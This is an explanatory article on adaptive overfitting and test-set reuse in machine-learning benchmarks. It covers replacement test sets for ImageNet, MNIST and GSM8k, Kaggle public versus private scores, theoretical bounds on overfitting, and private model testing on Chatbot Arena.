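The Flickr photographs were like pile B. They were fresh search results and on average much worse than the original ImageNet photographs, which had already passed a quality check. A Flickr photograph with a measured frequency of 75 percent was therefore more likely than an original with the same measured frequency to be a mediocre photograph with lucky ratings. The same selection effect raises the best of 400 coin-flip scores, but here it made the test harder instead of making a model look better.

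To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2 percent for the original photographs and 80.7 percent for the replacements. The new set was therefore 4.5 points behind the original, although it had earlier appeared to be two points ahead. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the new workers had to meet stricter requirements.

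They also found the bias in the earlier ratings. They chose photographs using five workers' ratings and held out the rest. Those five workers' ratings overstated the photographs' true selection frequency by two to three points.

Then they estimated how the models would have scored on new photographs that were as easy to recognise as the old ones. Reweighting the new photographs by the new ratings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 ratings are noisy, though, so some of the bias remained. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the underlying frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. By that last estimate, about 70 percent of the original drop came from the way the new set was built.

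The correction also changes the slope, from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01 with an uncertainty of 0.09. This removes one argument against overfitting, since progress on the new set no longer clearly outpaces progress on the old. But it isn't an argument for overfitting, because the slope isn't clearly below 1. The correction also leaves much less room for inflation shared by all models, since the remaining 3.6 points include both any such inflation and the effects of every other difference between the two sets, such as workers judging photographs by slightly different standards several years later.

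### The lost digits of MNIST

MNIST allows a cleaner comparison because its creators made the fresh test set themselves. In 1994 they prepared 60,000 test images of handwritten digits from a collection belonging to NIST, the American standards agency. They distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow at the time, and the other 50,000 were lost.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the lost test digits. They worked out the original image processing by trial and error, comparing their results with the published training digits until they could match almost every one to its source. Then they applied the same processing to the lost digits. The reconstructions are accurate enough for testing. LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, had an error rate of 0.82 percent on the published test digits and 0.81 percent on the reconstructed versions of the same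 digits.

| Model | Error on the 10,000 published digits (%) | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best model tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

All the models made slightly more errors on the recovered digits, but their ranking barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they were nearly tied on both sets. The nearest neighbours method labels a digit by looking at the most similar training digits, and the number of neighbours that worked best on the published digits also worked best on the recovered ones. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than feared, and they credit the stable ranking to comparing classifiers on the same digits.

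It is uncertain whether the effect even exists. The higher error rates in the table are not independent evidence, because all the models were tested on the same 10,000 published digits, and if those were slightly easy, every model would look slightly too good. For LeNet-5, the difference is about two and a half standard errors, which is rather large to be chance. But half of the published digits came in one consecutive block from only 48 Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting, so they were not a random sample. Nearest neighbours also has hardly anything to tune, yet its error rate rose by about as much as LeNet-5's.

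Whatever the cause, the losses are small. No model in the table lost more than 0.41 points, even after hundreds of publications had reported results on the same 10,000 digits over 25 years. But in relative terms, VGG-11 made over 40 percent more errors on the recovered digits, so a claim to have cut the MNIST error rate from 0.4 to 0.3 percent would need a fresh test.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

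Image benchmarks might be a special case, since most of the models tested on them are similar. Kaggle competitions cover many kinds of data and methods, and each has a fresh test set built in. Kaggle splits the test examples, normally at random, into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples but see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. A random split makes the private part no harder than the public one, so public scores that are systematically higher than private ones point to overfitting.

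Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, a line fitted to the two scores ran close to the diagonal, where the scores are equal. Contestants who improved their public score generally improved their private score by as much.

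Any damage should be greatest among the submissions with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10 percent. In two of the four largest competitions, the fitted line now departed visibly from the diagonal, but only by about one point. The public scores were too high in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge but too low in a speech-recognition challenge.

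Ordinary practice in the speech challenge was far from the worst case. The challenge had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. If the examples had been yes-or-no questions with random answers, one contestant could have used that many submissions to build a majority vote of coin flips. The formula Φ(0.8·√(k/n)) puts the public score of that vote at about 99 percent. Roelofs and colleagues could see no inflation from the real submissions, which were made by people trying to recognise speech.

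They then asked whether the differences between public and private scores were larger than a random split would produce, and often they were. Such differences were most common among the top 10 percent of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as adaptive overfitting predicts. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, however, a difference far below one point can be statistically significant. The test also treats submissions as independent, although many contestants use the same software. These results are the study's best sign that contestants overfitted, but they also suggest that the effect was very small.

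Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had clearly higher public than private scores. Roelofs and colleagues count none of them as a case of adaptive overfitting, because each had another defect:

- In a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data.
- A competition on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
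- One competition had just 90 public test examples.
- Two competitions had private test sets of 100 and 209 examples.

In these competitions, the gap also shrank among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting should have widened it.

Setting aside the robot competition is reasonable, since a faulty split is a different problem, but excluding the tiny test sets is harder to justify. With 90 examples, chance alone moves a score by about four points, so a large gap is weak evidence of overfitting. But adaptive reuse should also do the most damage when the public test set is small, and Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that contestants can then more easily work out which examples are public. Their finding of little overfitting therefore applies to competitions with large, properly divided test sets. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

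The Kaggle evidence has two further limits. For the 86 competitions scored by other measures, Kaggle had published only total scores, so the researchers could not calculate how much variation to expect from chance. Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to trust the public score, because they know a hidden one will decide the prize, while researchers who publish ImageNet scores face no such check.

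### Language models and GSM8k

The studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle predate chatbots, and the models they examined learned from training sets that researchers could inspect. Contamination is hard to rule out with language models, so a fresh test set will still reveal an inflated score, but researchers can no longer tell from it whether tuning or contamination is the cause.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8k, the collection of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GSM1k contains 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. For each problem, the writers saw three GSM8k examples and aimed for a given number of solution steps. Other people solved the problems independently. The team discarded any problem on which the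 answers disagreed, then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

Zhang and colleagues used human annotators to test whether the new problems were harder, a concern raised by the ImageNet results. Given four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, annotators picked the odd one out 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets, though they were too weak at mathematics for this to be a sensitive check.

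The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time, including those from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by contrast, models with similar scores lost similar amounts. Because the drops on GSM1k were uneven, GSM8k can rank models in the wrong order.

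The models with large drops could do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether contamination caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the paper's abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link). But Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained with feedback on each step of its solutions, had one of the largest drops and assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were also exceptions. They assigned the problems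 a high probability and showed hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that contamination is the whole explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data that resemble the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of a model to release. Choosing a version this way is grad student descent on the test set, but the study does not show how many of the 8 points it accounts for. Selecting by GSM8k scores and training on web data that contained GSM8k would both lead to a drop on GSM1k.

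Comparing older with newer models worked for ImageNet but does not help here, because newer language models have both gone through more tuning and been trained on more web pages that discuss the benchmark. A small drop also does not prove that a model's training data were clean, since a model that can solve every problem anyway gains nothing from having seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the strongest models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

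*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports on versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that researchers deliberately overfitted to benchmark data. Four of them scored between 98.2 and 99.7 percent on GSM8k, while the best model on a well-known public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 95.6 percent. Because the contamination was deliberate, the experiment does not measure how much commercial models gain by accident. But it does mean that a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of ability unless one knows how the model was trained.

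New questions also stop being a reliable test sooner than new photographs did. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once the problems are on the web, developers can train on them without noticing, and a new comparison needs new problems.

### Rankings and scores

Hardt draws a general lesson from the older benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that announces his 2025 book. Statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. He accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks they still drove real progress, and he reconciles the two by separating rankings from scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order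 of the models tends to stay the same.

His strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet in size but in almost nothing else. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is a more severe test for overfitting than a replacement test set, because a design that had won on ImageNet only by suiting the quirks of 50,000 particular photographs would not be expected to win again after fresh training on unrelated images.

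A researcher choosing which design to build on needs only a stable ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes such comparisons as the main use of benchmarks in machine learning, where researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier one. But a hospital can't use a ranking to learn how often a classifier will be wrong. The best model's error rate rose from 17 percent on ImageNet to 28 percent on its replacement, and it would make little difference to the hospital that most of the increase came from harder photographs rather than overfitting.

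Hardt does not expect rankings of language models to be as dependable. A weaker model may come out ahead because its training data happened to prepare it better for the test. He recommends training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the comparison, so that all are equally prepared. This would reduce the advantage a model gets from contamination, but it would not undo the choices of a developer who had already picked the model for its score on that benchmark.

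Many language-model benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which introduces an instability unrelated to reuse. Hardt compares such a benchmark to an election in which each task votes on the models. Adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can reverse the order of the top models, just as an irrelevant candidate can change the outcome in some voting systems.

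## Why was the damage smaller than the theory allows?

With 400 submissions, an analyst can push a score on 4,000 coin-toss labels ten points too high. The famous benchmarks received far more submissions than that, yet they show little sign of adaptive overfitting. In the coin-toss attack, the 400 classifiers have nothing in common, each item has only two possible labels, the analyst uses every score she has seen, and her final classifier depends on all 400 classifiers. Ordinary research differs in each of these respects, and theorists have proposed an explanation based on each difference.

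All four explanations lower the ceiling on adaptive overfitting. None of them predicts how much will actually occur below it.

### Similar models

If two models get the same items right and wrong, chance affects their scores in the same way. A test set that happens to have many easy photographs raises both scores, so picking the higher one adds little further inflation.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 ImageNet models. They counted two models as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. Models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ that made their mistakes independently would agree with probability

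μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂),

which averages 62 percent over the 2,145 pairs. The actual average was 85 percent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the photographs, and all were wrong on 4.7 percent.

Picking the best score inflates it less when models make similar mistakes. If 400 models fixed in advance each had a true accuracy of 75.6 percent, the average of the 66, the standard error of each score on 50,000 photographs would be 0.19 percentage points. With independent mistakes, the best score would on average be 2.97 × 0.19 = 0.57 points too high. If instead any two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the photographs, only the other 15 percent could make their scores differ. The standard deviation of that difference would fall from √(0.369/50,000) = 0.27 points to √(0.15/50,000) = 0.17, and the inflation of the best score would shrink in the same proportion, to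 about 0.36 points.

The plain union bound misses this because it adds up the chances of 400 errors as if no two ever happened together. Mania and colleagues choose a reference model and count another model's error only when the reference model's score is not also well off. For any t between 0 and ε,

Pr(some Zⱼ ≥ ε) ≤ Pr(Z₁ ≥ ε − t) + Σ Pr(Zⱼ ≥ ε and Z₁ < ε − t),

where Zⱼ is again the luck in model j's score and the sum runs over all models except the first. If the models are alike, the combined events in the sum are rare.

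Their general result uses N reference models. Each tested model must agree on at least a share η of items with one reference model that is no better than itself and one that is no worse. Then, unless η is extremely close to 1, with probability 1 − d no score is off by more than the larger of

√(2·ln(4N/d)/n) and √(32(1 − η)·ln(4k/d)/n).

The number of tested models, k, appears only in the second term, where the disagreement 1 − η scales it down. In the conference version, Mania and colleagues add a simple case in which one reference model is enough. The number of models that researchers can safely test is then proportional to ε/(1 − η), so halving the disagreement doubles that number.

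For ImageNet, the plain union bound allows researchers to score 257,397 fixed models while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95 percent confidence. If every pair of models agrees on at least 85 percent of photographs, the number is about four times as high. But 85 percent was the average, so many pairs fall short. Even with that level of agreement, the margin of error for the same number of models would be only about 4 percent narrower, because the margin grows very slowly as models are added.

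A much larger figure, 100 million models, requires the further assumption that some photographs are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not err independently on the hard photographs, but they expect the true number to be even higher as a result.

For adaptive reuse, the theorem requires similarity across the whole tree of models that the analyst might have submitted, and much more of it than anyone has measured. With 100 rounds of exact scores on 50,000 items, the formula gives a margin of 29.5 points without any similarity. Similarity can cut this to 9.5 points, but only if every model in the tree matches at least one reference model on 98.5 percent of items, and there are far fewer reference models than branches. A similar improvement over 1,000 rounds requires 99.98 percent agreement.

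Mania and colleagues found 97.5 percent agreement among 20 random models from an automated search over network designs on CIFAR-10. But those models were 96.8 percent accurate, so they would have agreed on 93.8 percent of pictures even if their mistakes had been independent. Similarity therefore explains the stability of comparisons between models on the same test set better than it explains why adaptive reuse did so little harm.

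### Many possible labels

The coin-toss attack accumulates small gains from lucky guesses, and these gains are smaller when there are more labels. With m equally common labels and n test items, a random classifier's score has a standard deviation of about 1/√(mn) when m is large. On 50,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points for two labels and 0.014 for 1,000.

*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) describes an attack that needs only one submission before the final one. The attacker first gives every item label 1. If the share of correct guesses is at least 1 divided by the number of labels, she submits the same answers as her final ones. Otherwise she switches every item to label 2. On a test set the size of ImageNet's, with 1,000 equally likely labels, each label belongs to about 50 items, give or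 take 7, so she gains only a few correct answers. With more submissions, she divides the items into groups and does much the same in each group.

In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt had already proved a limit for attackers who know nothing about the labels. Apart from constants and logarithms, k submissions can raise the score above chance by no more than the larger of

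√(k/(mn)) and k/n.

Acharya and Suresh found fast procedures that reach this limit in both ranges, again up to logarithmic factors. When the first term is larger, an attacker needs about five times as many submissions with ten labels as with two to get the same inflation. Ten bits can encode any of 1,000 labels, so storage cannot explain the difference.

The second term becomes the larger one after about n/m submissions, which is 1,000 for CIFAR-10 but only 50 for ImageNet. After that, extra labels hardly lower the ceiling. At 5,000 submissions to ImageNet, k/n is 10 points, while √(k/n), the rate for two labels, is 32 points. Having many labels still lowers the ceiling considerably, but a 10-point ceiling would allow serious damage.

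A real analyst also knows a lot about the labels. If a handwritten digit is clearly either a 4 or a 9, the other eight labels offer no protection. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt tested this on ImageNet with an ordinary network that had an accuracy of 75.1 percent. They gave their attack 5,200 submissions and three ways of using the network's predictions:

- Using the predictions only as a guide to which labels were likely raised the score by 0.42 points.
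- Attacking only the 10,000 photographs on which the network was least confident raised it by 1.44 points.
- Also restricting each of those photographs to the network's two favourite labels raised it by 3.0 points.

The last version turns a problem with 1,000 labels into one with two. Still, 5,200 submissions designed only to overfit gained a modest three points. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt doubt that a well-meaning researcher would carry out such an attack by accident, although a cleverer one could gain more.

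### Analysts who forget

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, start from what the analyst remembers. Her state of knowledge hₜ changes with each new score aₜ,

hₜ₊₁ = ψₜ(hₜ, aₜ),

and she chooses her next model from this state alone. They call her progressive if she gives recent results the most weight. Formally, there is a number λ below 1 such that

‖ψₜ(h, a) − ψₜ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − h′‖.

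If two analysts with different histories see the same new score, their states move closer together. With λ = 0.5, ten rounds of seeing the same scores shrink the difference between their states to about a thousandth of its original size.

Zrnic and Hardt also assume that memory has a finite resolution Δ, since people usually look at only the first few digits of a result. Old differences eventually become too small to register, and only the last K scores can affect what the analyst does next. Over t rounds, the error then grows like √(K·ln t/n), apart from other logarithmic factors, instead of √(t/n). With two scaling constants set to 1,

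K = ln(1/(λ(1 − λ)Δ))/ln(1/λ).

With a resolution of 0.001, this gives 12 rounds for λ = 0.5, 88 for λ = 0.9 and about 1,150 for λ = 0.99. In a search of 1,000 rounds, forgetting therefore doesn't help an analyst whose old impressions fade by only 1 percent per round.

A conservative analyst, by contrast, stays close to her starting point and reacts less and less to new scores, until after some number of rounds, K, they no longer change her state. The guarantee that Zrnic and Hardt prove for her assumes that the organisers add random noise to each score, which organisers of ordinary benchmarks do not do. Even with exact scores, her tree of possible models stops branching after K rounds, so the margin scales with √K and hardly grows in later rounds.

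Zrnic and Hardt prove that an analyst who can see only her last few models and their scores can overfit as badly as one who sees everything, because a model can carry a record of earlier results. The student with the cat and dog photographs may have forgotten every score from her first week, but the changes she kept that week are still in her model. The theorem applies only if the effect of those early choices fades too, and in grad student descent it often doesn't.

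### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, set aside the number of attempts and count the bits needed to specify the model that came out of them. At most 2ᵇ descriptions are b bits long. If a fixed reader turns each description into a model, we can list all the resulting models before anyone draws the test set, and the union bound for fixed models applies to the list. Replacing k with 2ᵇ gives

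ε = √((b·ln 2 + ln(2/d))/(2n)).

Even if the researcher looked at the test scores thousands of times before settling on a description, her model is on the list, so the margin covers it.

Arora and Zhang describe the recipe for training a network rather than the millions of numbers inside the trained network, which would make the description too long to be useful. Those numbers start at random values, but the description can leave out the starting values because a recipe counts as reproducible only if it works for most of them. A student who relies on one lucky random seed has to include the seed, which makes the description longer.

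The reader is an imaginary referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. He is named after Rip van Winkle, who slept for years in the story. He understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because that technique is older than ImageNet, but "use batch normalization" refers to a later technique, so the description has to give him the formula, which takes about 100 bits. Batch normalization may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like ImageNet. Arora and Zhang draw the formula as a diagram with 12 nodes and use 60 bits for its arrows and 33 for the meaning of the nodes. They count English text at one bit per character, based on estimates of how predictable English is.

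For the network ResNet-152, they arrive at 426 bits. Allowed five guesses per photograph, the network had an error rate of 4.49 percent on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Because low error rates vary less by chance, Arora and Zhang use a tighter formula than the one above. The upper limit *p* on the true error rate solves

*p* = 0.0449 + √(2·ln 2·*p*(1 − *p*)·(b + log₂(C/d))/n),

where C = 5,000 is the longest description they allow and d = 0.05. The logarithm is then 16.6. Setting *p* = 0.0739 on the right-hand side gives 0.0449 + 0.0290 = 0.0739, so the true error rate is at most 7.39 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

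The figure of 426 bits holds only if the referee already knows AlexNet, from which later networks took much of their training procedure. AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 competition data and submitted their paper before the 2012 competition began, so the network may well be independent of the 2012 images. The table shows the results with and without this prior knowledge.

| Network | Measured error (%) | Bits if the referee knows AlexNet | Limit on true error (%) | Bits if he does not | Limit on true error (%) |
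|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49 | 426 | 7.39 | 729 | 8.49 |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29 | 362 | 8.08 | 741 | 9.55 |

These limits rule out severe inflation of scores, but they are too loose to confirm that ResNet-152 is the better network. Its lead is 0.8 points, while the margins are 2.8 points or more. The looseness is not only a weakness of the proof, because 426 bits can be enough to inflate a score. If the reader can generate the same list of 426 classifiers that guess at random, one bit per classifier is enough to show which ones should have their predictions reversed. On 50,000 random labels, a majority vote of the adjusted classifiers would then score about three points too high.

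The count also depends on judgement. If each word counts as ten bits, instead of each character as one bit, the shorter ResNet-152 description grows to 556 bits and the limit rises to 7.89 percent. Arora and Zhang also chose the referee's vocabulary in hindsight. They included AdaDelta, a training algorithm published about two months after the 2012 competition, on the grounds that its paper had not used ImageNet.

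### What the expert may know

The proof only works if the referee doesn't know the test labels. The list of 2ᵇ models consists of whatever the referee would build from each possible description, and it must not depend on those labels. If the referee had memorised them, the instruction "give each photograph the label you remember" would produce a perfect score in a few dozen characters. The description would be short because the referee already had the information about the test set.

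Real experts have a milder form of this problem. An engineer today needs only the description "ResNet-152 with the usual settings", which is 34 characters long. At 34 bits, the formula would limit the true error rate to 5.3 percent. But researchers worked out that design and those settings while watching ImageNet scores, so the engineer's background knowledge may already contain some of the luck that the limit is supposed to exclude. The referee's description takes hundreds of bits because it has to spell out everything learned since the test set appeared.

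The same problem arises when the reader is a language model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the description-length idea with AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They warn that a model may have memorised parts of the validation data before the experiment began, in which case a short prompt would not be its only source of information about those data.

### Determined and faster searchers

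The four explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect several to work together. Similarity between models reduces how many behave differently, and a short description limits the information a researcher has to pass on to specify one. These two probably support each other, because recipes assembled from the same few familiar parts tend to produce similar models.

These explanations are not equally easy to test. Anyone with two models' predictions can measure their agreement, and anyone can try to write a shorter recipe. A successful attempt lowers the limit, but a failed one does not prove that no shorter recipe exists. Measuring how quickly a research community forgets is much harder. Arora and Zhang consider that explanation ultimately untestable and object that it gives no guidance on noticing overfitting when it happens. They also criticise the similarity argument for assuming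 independent mistakes on hard examples, but this criticism applies only to the figure of 100 million models, not to the fourfold gain. They doubt the many-labels result because its proof uses an unnatural distribution of labels. This is a fair objection, although the attack on real ImageNet photographs partly answers it.

Two of the explanations don't apply to a determined attacker, because she can submit models that have nothing in common and keep every score. The limit for many labels holds only while she knows little about the labels, and she can learn a lot about them from a good model. The description-length bound still holds, but it is of little use here. Its margin widens with the length of the description, and a classifier built from thousands of chance patterns in the test set usually takes thousands of bits to describe.

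Even a fast program raises the expected inflation only slowly if it works through a list of settings fixed in advance, and similarity among the attempts slows the rise further. If the program adapts to the scores and keeps a complete log, the argument from fading memory doesn't apply. The description length of the final recipe doesn't depend on the number of attempts. After a million attempts, a program could end up with a recipe that fits on an index card, or with thirty hyperparameters tuned to ten bits each, which would add 300 bits that a person might never have bothered to tune.

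The effect of those bits depends on the size of the test set. With the student's 1,000 photographs, even a 50-bit description leaves a margin of 14 points.

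## When does choosing by test results do harm?

A researcher who picks the model with the highest test score usually gets a better model than one who picks at random, though that score tends to overstate the model's performance. The harm depends on how much of the model's lead over the others is due to luck.

Suppose the true accuracies of k candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and chance adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to each score. Write m for the expected largest of k standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.97 for 400. On average, the winner's score is then m·√(τ² + σ²) above the candidates' mean accuracy. That lead divides in proportion to the two variances:

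real advantage = m·τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

luck = m·σ²/√(τ² + σ²).

The student with the cat and dog photographs compares ten models on her 1,000 test photographs, where σ is about 1.2 percentage points. If the models differ a lot (τ = 3 points), the winner scores 5.0 points above the average, and 4.3 of those points are real. If the models are nearly equal (τ = 0.3 points), the winner scores 1.9 points above the average, but 1.8 of those points are luck. With 50,000 test photographs, σ falls to 0.17 points, and the best of the nearly equal models scores 0.5 points above the average, of which 0.4 are real.

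Choosing by test score does the most harm when the test set is small and many candidates are nearly equal. A noisy metric has the same effect as a small test set. If only 20 of 1,000 test patients have a disease, the share of cases that a model detects is measured on only those 20 patients, and a measured share of 80 percent has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

Readers can't see the problem when a report shows only the best score. If the student published all ten scores, readers could check whether the scores vary more than they would by chance alone.

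### Picking the best of ten on 2,047 datasets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much this kind of choice adds to a score across 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table in which every row belongs to one of two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. The median dataset has 1,901 rows.

The scores are AUCs, short for "area under the curve". A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

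Roth prepared 19 configurations: nine random forests (which combine many decision trees), five single decision trees and five logistic regressions. The "peeking" procedure drew k of them at random and reported the one with the highest test AUC. The baseline drew one at random. Both used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

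| Configurations compared (k) | Average gain in AUC over the baseline | Datasets with a gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20 |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33 |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84 |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92 |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92 |

The average difference at k = 1 should be zero, because there is only one candidate to choose, yet it is negative. Roth attributes this to noise, because a single test AUC is less stable than the cross-validated baseline. But such noise should largely cancel out over 2,047 datasets, and the average is about 25 standard errors below zero. The two procedures must differ in some systematic way that Roth does not identify. Selecting the baseline from several candidates would produce this pattern, although Roth describes the baseline as a random pick. If the same offset is present at every k, going from one candidate to ten raises the score by 0.061 rather than 0.040.

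The gain of 0.040 also doesn't measure harm, because some of the 19 configurations really are better than others, so an honest search would beat a randomly chosen one too. To separate luck from real differences, Roth did another experiment, training the same algorithm with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. Roth assumes that all seeds produce equally good models, in which case the gain from reporting the best result is pure luck. Roth then repeated both experiments on random subsets of the larger datasets.

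| Rows used | Gain from best of ten configurations | Gain from best of ten seeds | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 232 |
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 239 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 239 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 239 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 152 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 94 |

From these figures, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90 percent of the peeking gain at the median dataset size but only 8 percent at 100,000 rows. In the large datasets, the gain comes mostly from choosing an algorithm that really is better.

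The formula predicts the direction of this result, but the 90 percent figure is shaky. Another experiment found that choosing the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, whose fitting involves no randomness. If 0.016 is the right figure for luck, luck accounts for 40 percent of the 0.040. The seed gain also fell suspiciously fast between 2,000 and 5,000 rows. It fell by 88 percent, whereas noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of rows would fall by 37 percent. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the group of datasets at the same point, from those with at least 2,000 rows to those with at least 10,000.

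When Roth compared whole datasets with each other instead of shrinking them, the peeking gain had almost no correlation with the logarithm of the number of rows (−0.04). Large datasets may still offer some protection, because the total gain can stay the same while the part due to luck shrinks.

### Tuning on the test set of CIFAR-10

Fregonara (2026) reaches a milder conclusion in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Fregonara tuned hyperparameters on the test data of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST-1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on the MNIST digits. The inflation was statistically significant but often small relative to other sources of noise. In many cases, tuning on the test set led to the same model as tuning on the validation set, and the ranking of the models did not change.

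The thesis is under embargo until June 2027 and its public abstract gives no effect sizes, so people outside the university can't yet check how small the inflation was. The most likely reason its result differs from Roth's is the baseline. Fregonara compares a search on the test set with an honest search on validation data, and both searches benefit from real differences between settings. When both choose the same model, they give the same test score, so the comparison shows no inflation. Roth's baseline involves no search, so the entire benefit of searching counts as a gain.

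Test set size probably matters too. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, while half of Roth's datasets have at most 1,901 rows for training and testing combined.

Fregonara concludes that *consistent* test-set tuning does not invalidate benchmarks. If researchers tune every model equally hard on the test set, the scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change when one competitor gets more attempts than another. On the student's 1,000 photographs, a team that submits the highest-scoring of ten equally good models will on average finish 1.8 points ahead of a team that submits only one.

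### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model with score R₁ beats one with score R₂ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning 57 percent of the votes.

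Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site before choosing which one to release. The other versions' scores stayed private. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 battles and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Academic laboratories had no private versions. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

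They also tried the practice themselves, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The first pair shows how far chance can move a model on a crowded leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects some real difference, since it is a little over two standard errors if the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals.

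To estimate the benefit of more attempts, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose versions score 1,200 on average. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the best version's lead. The summary box gives about 100 points with 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points with 20 versions.

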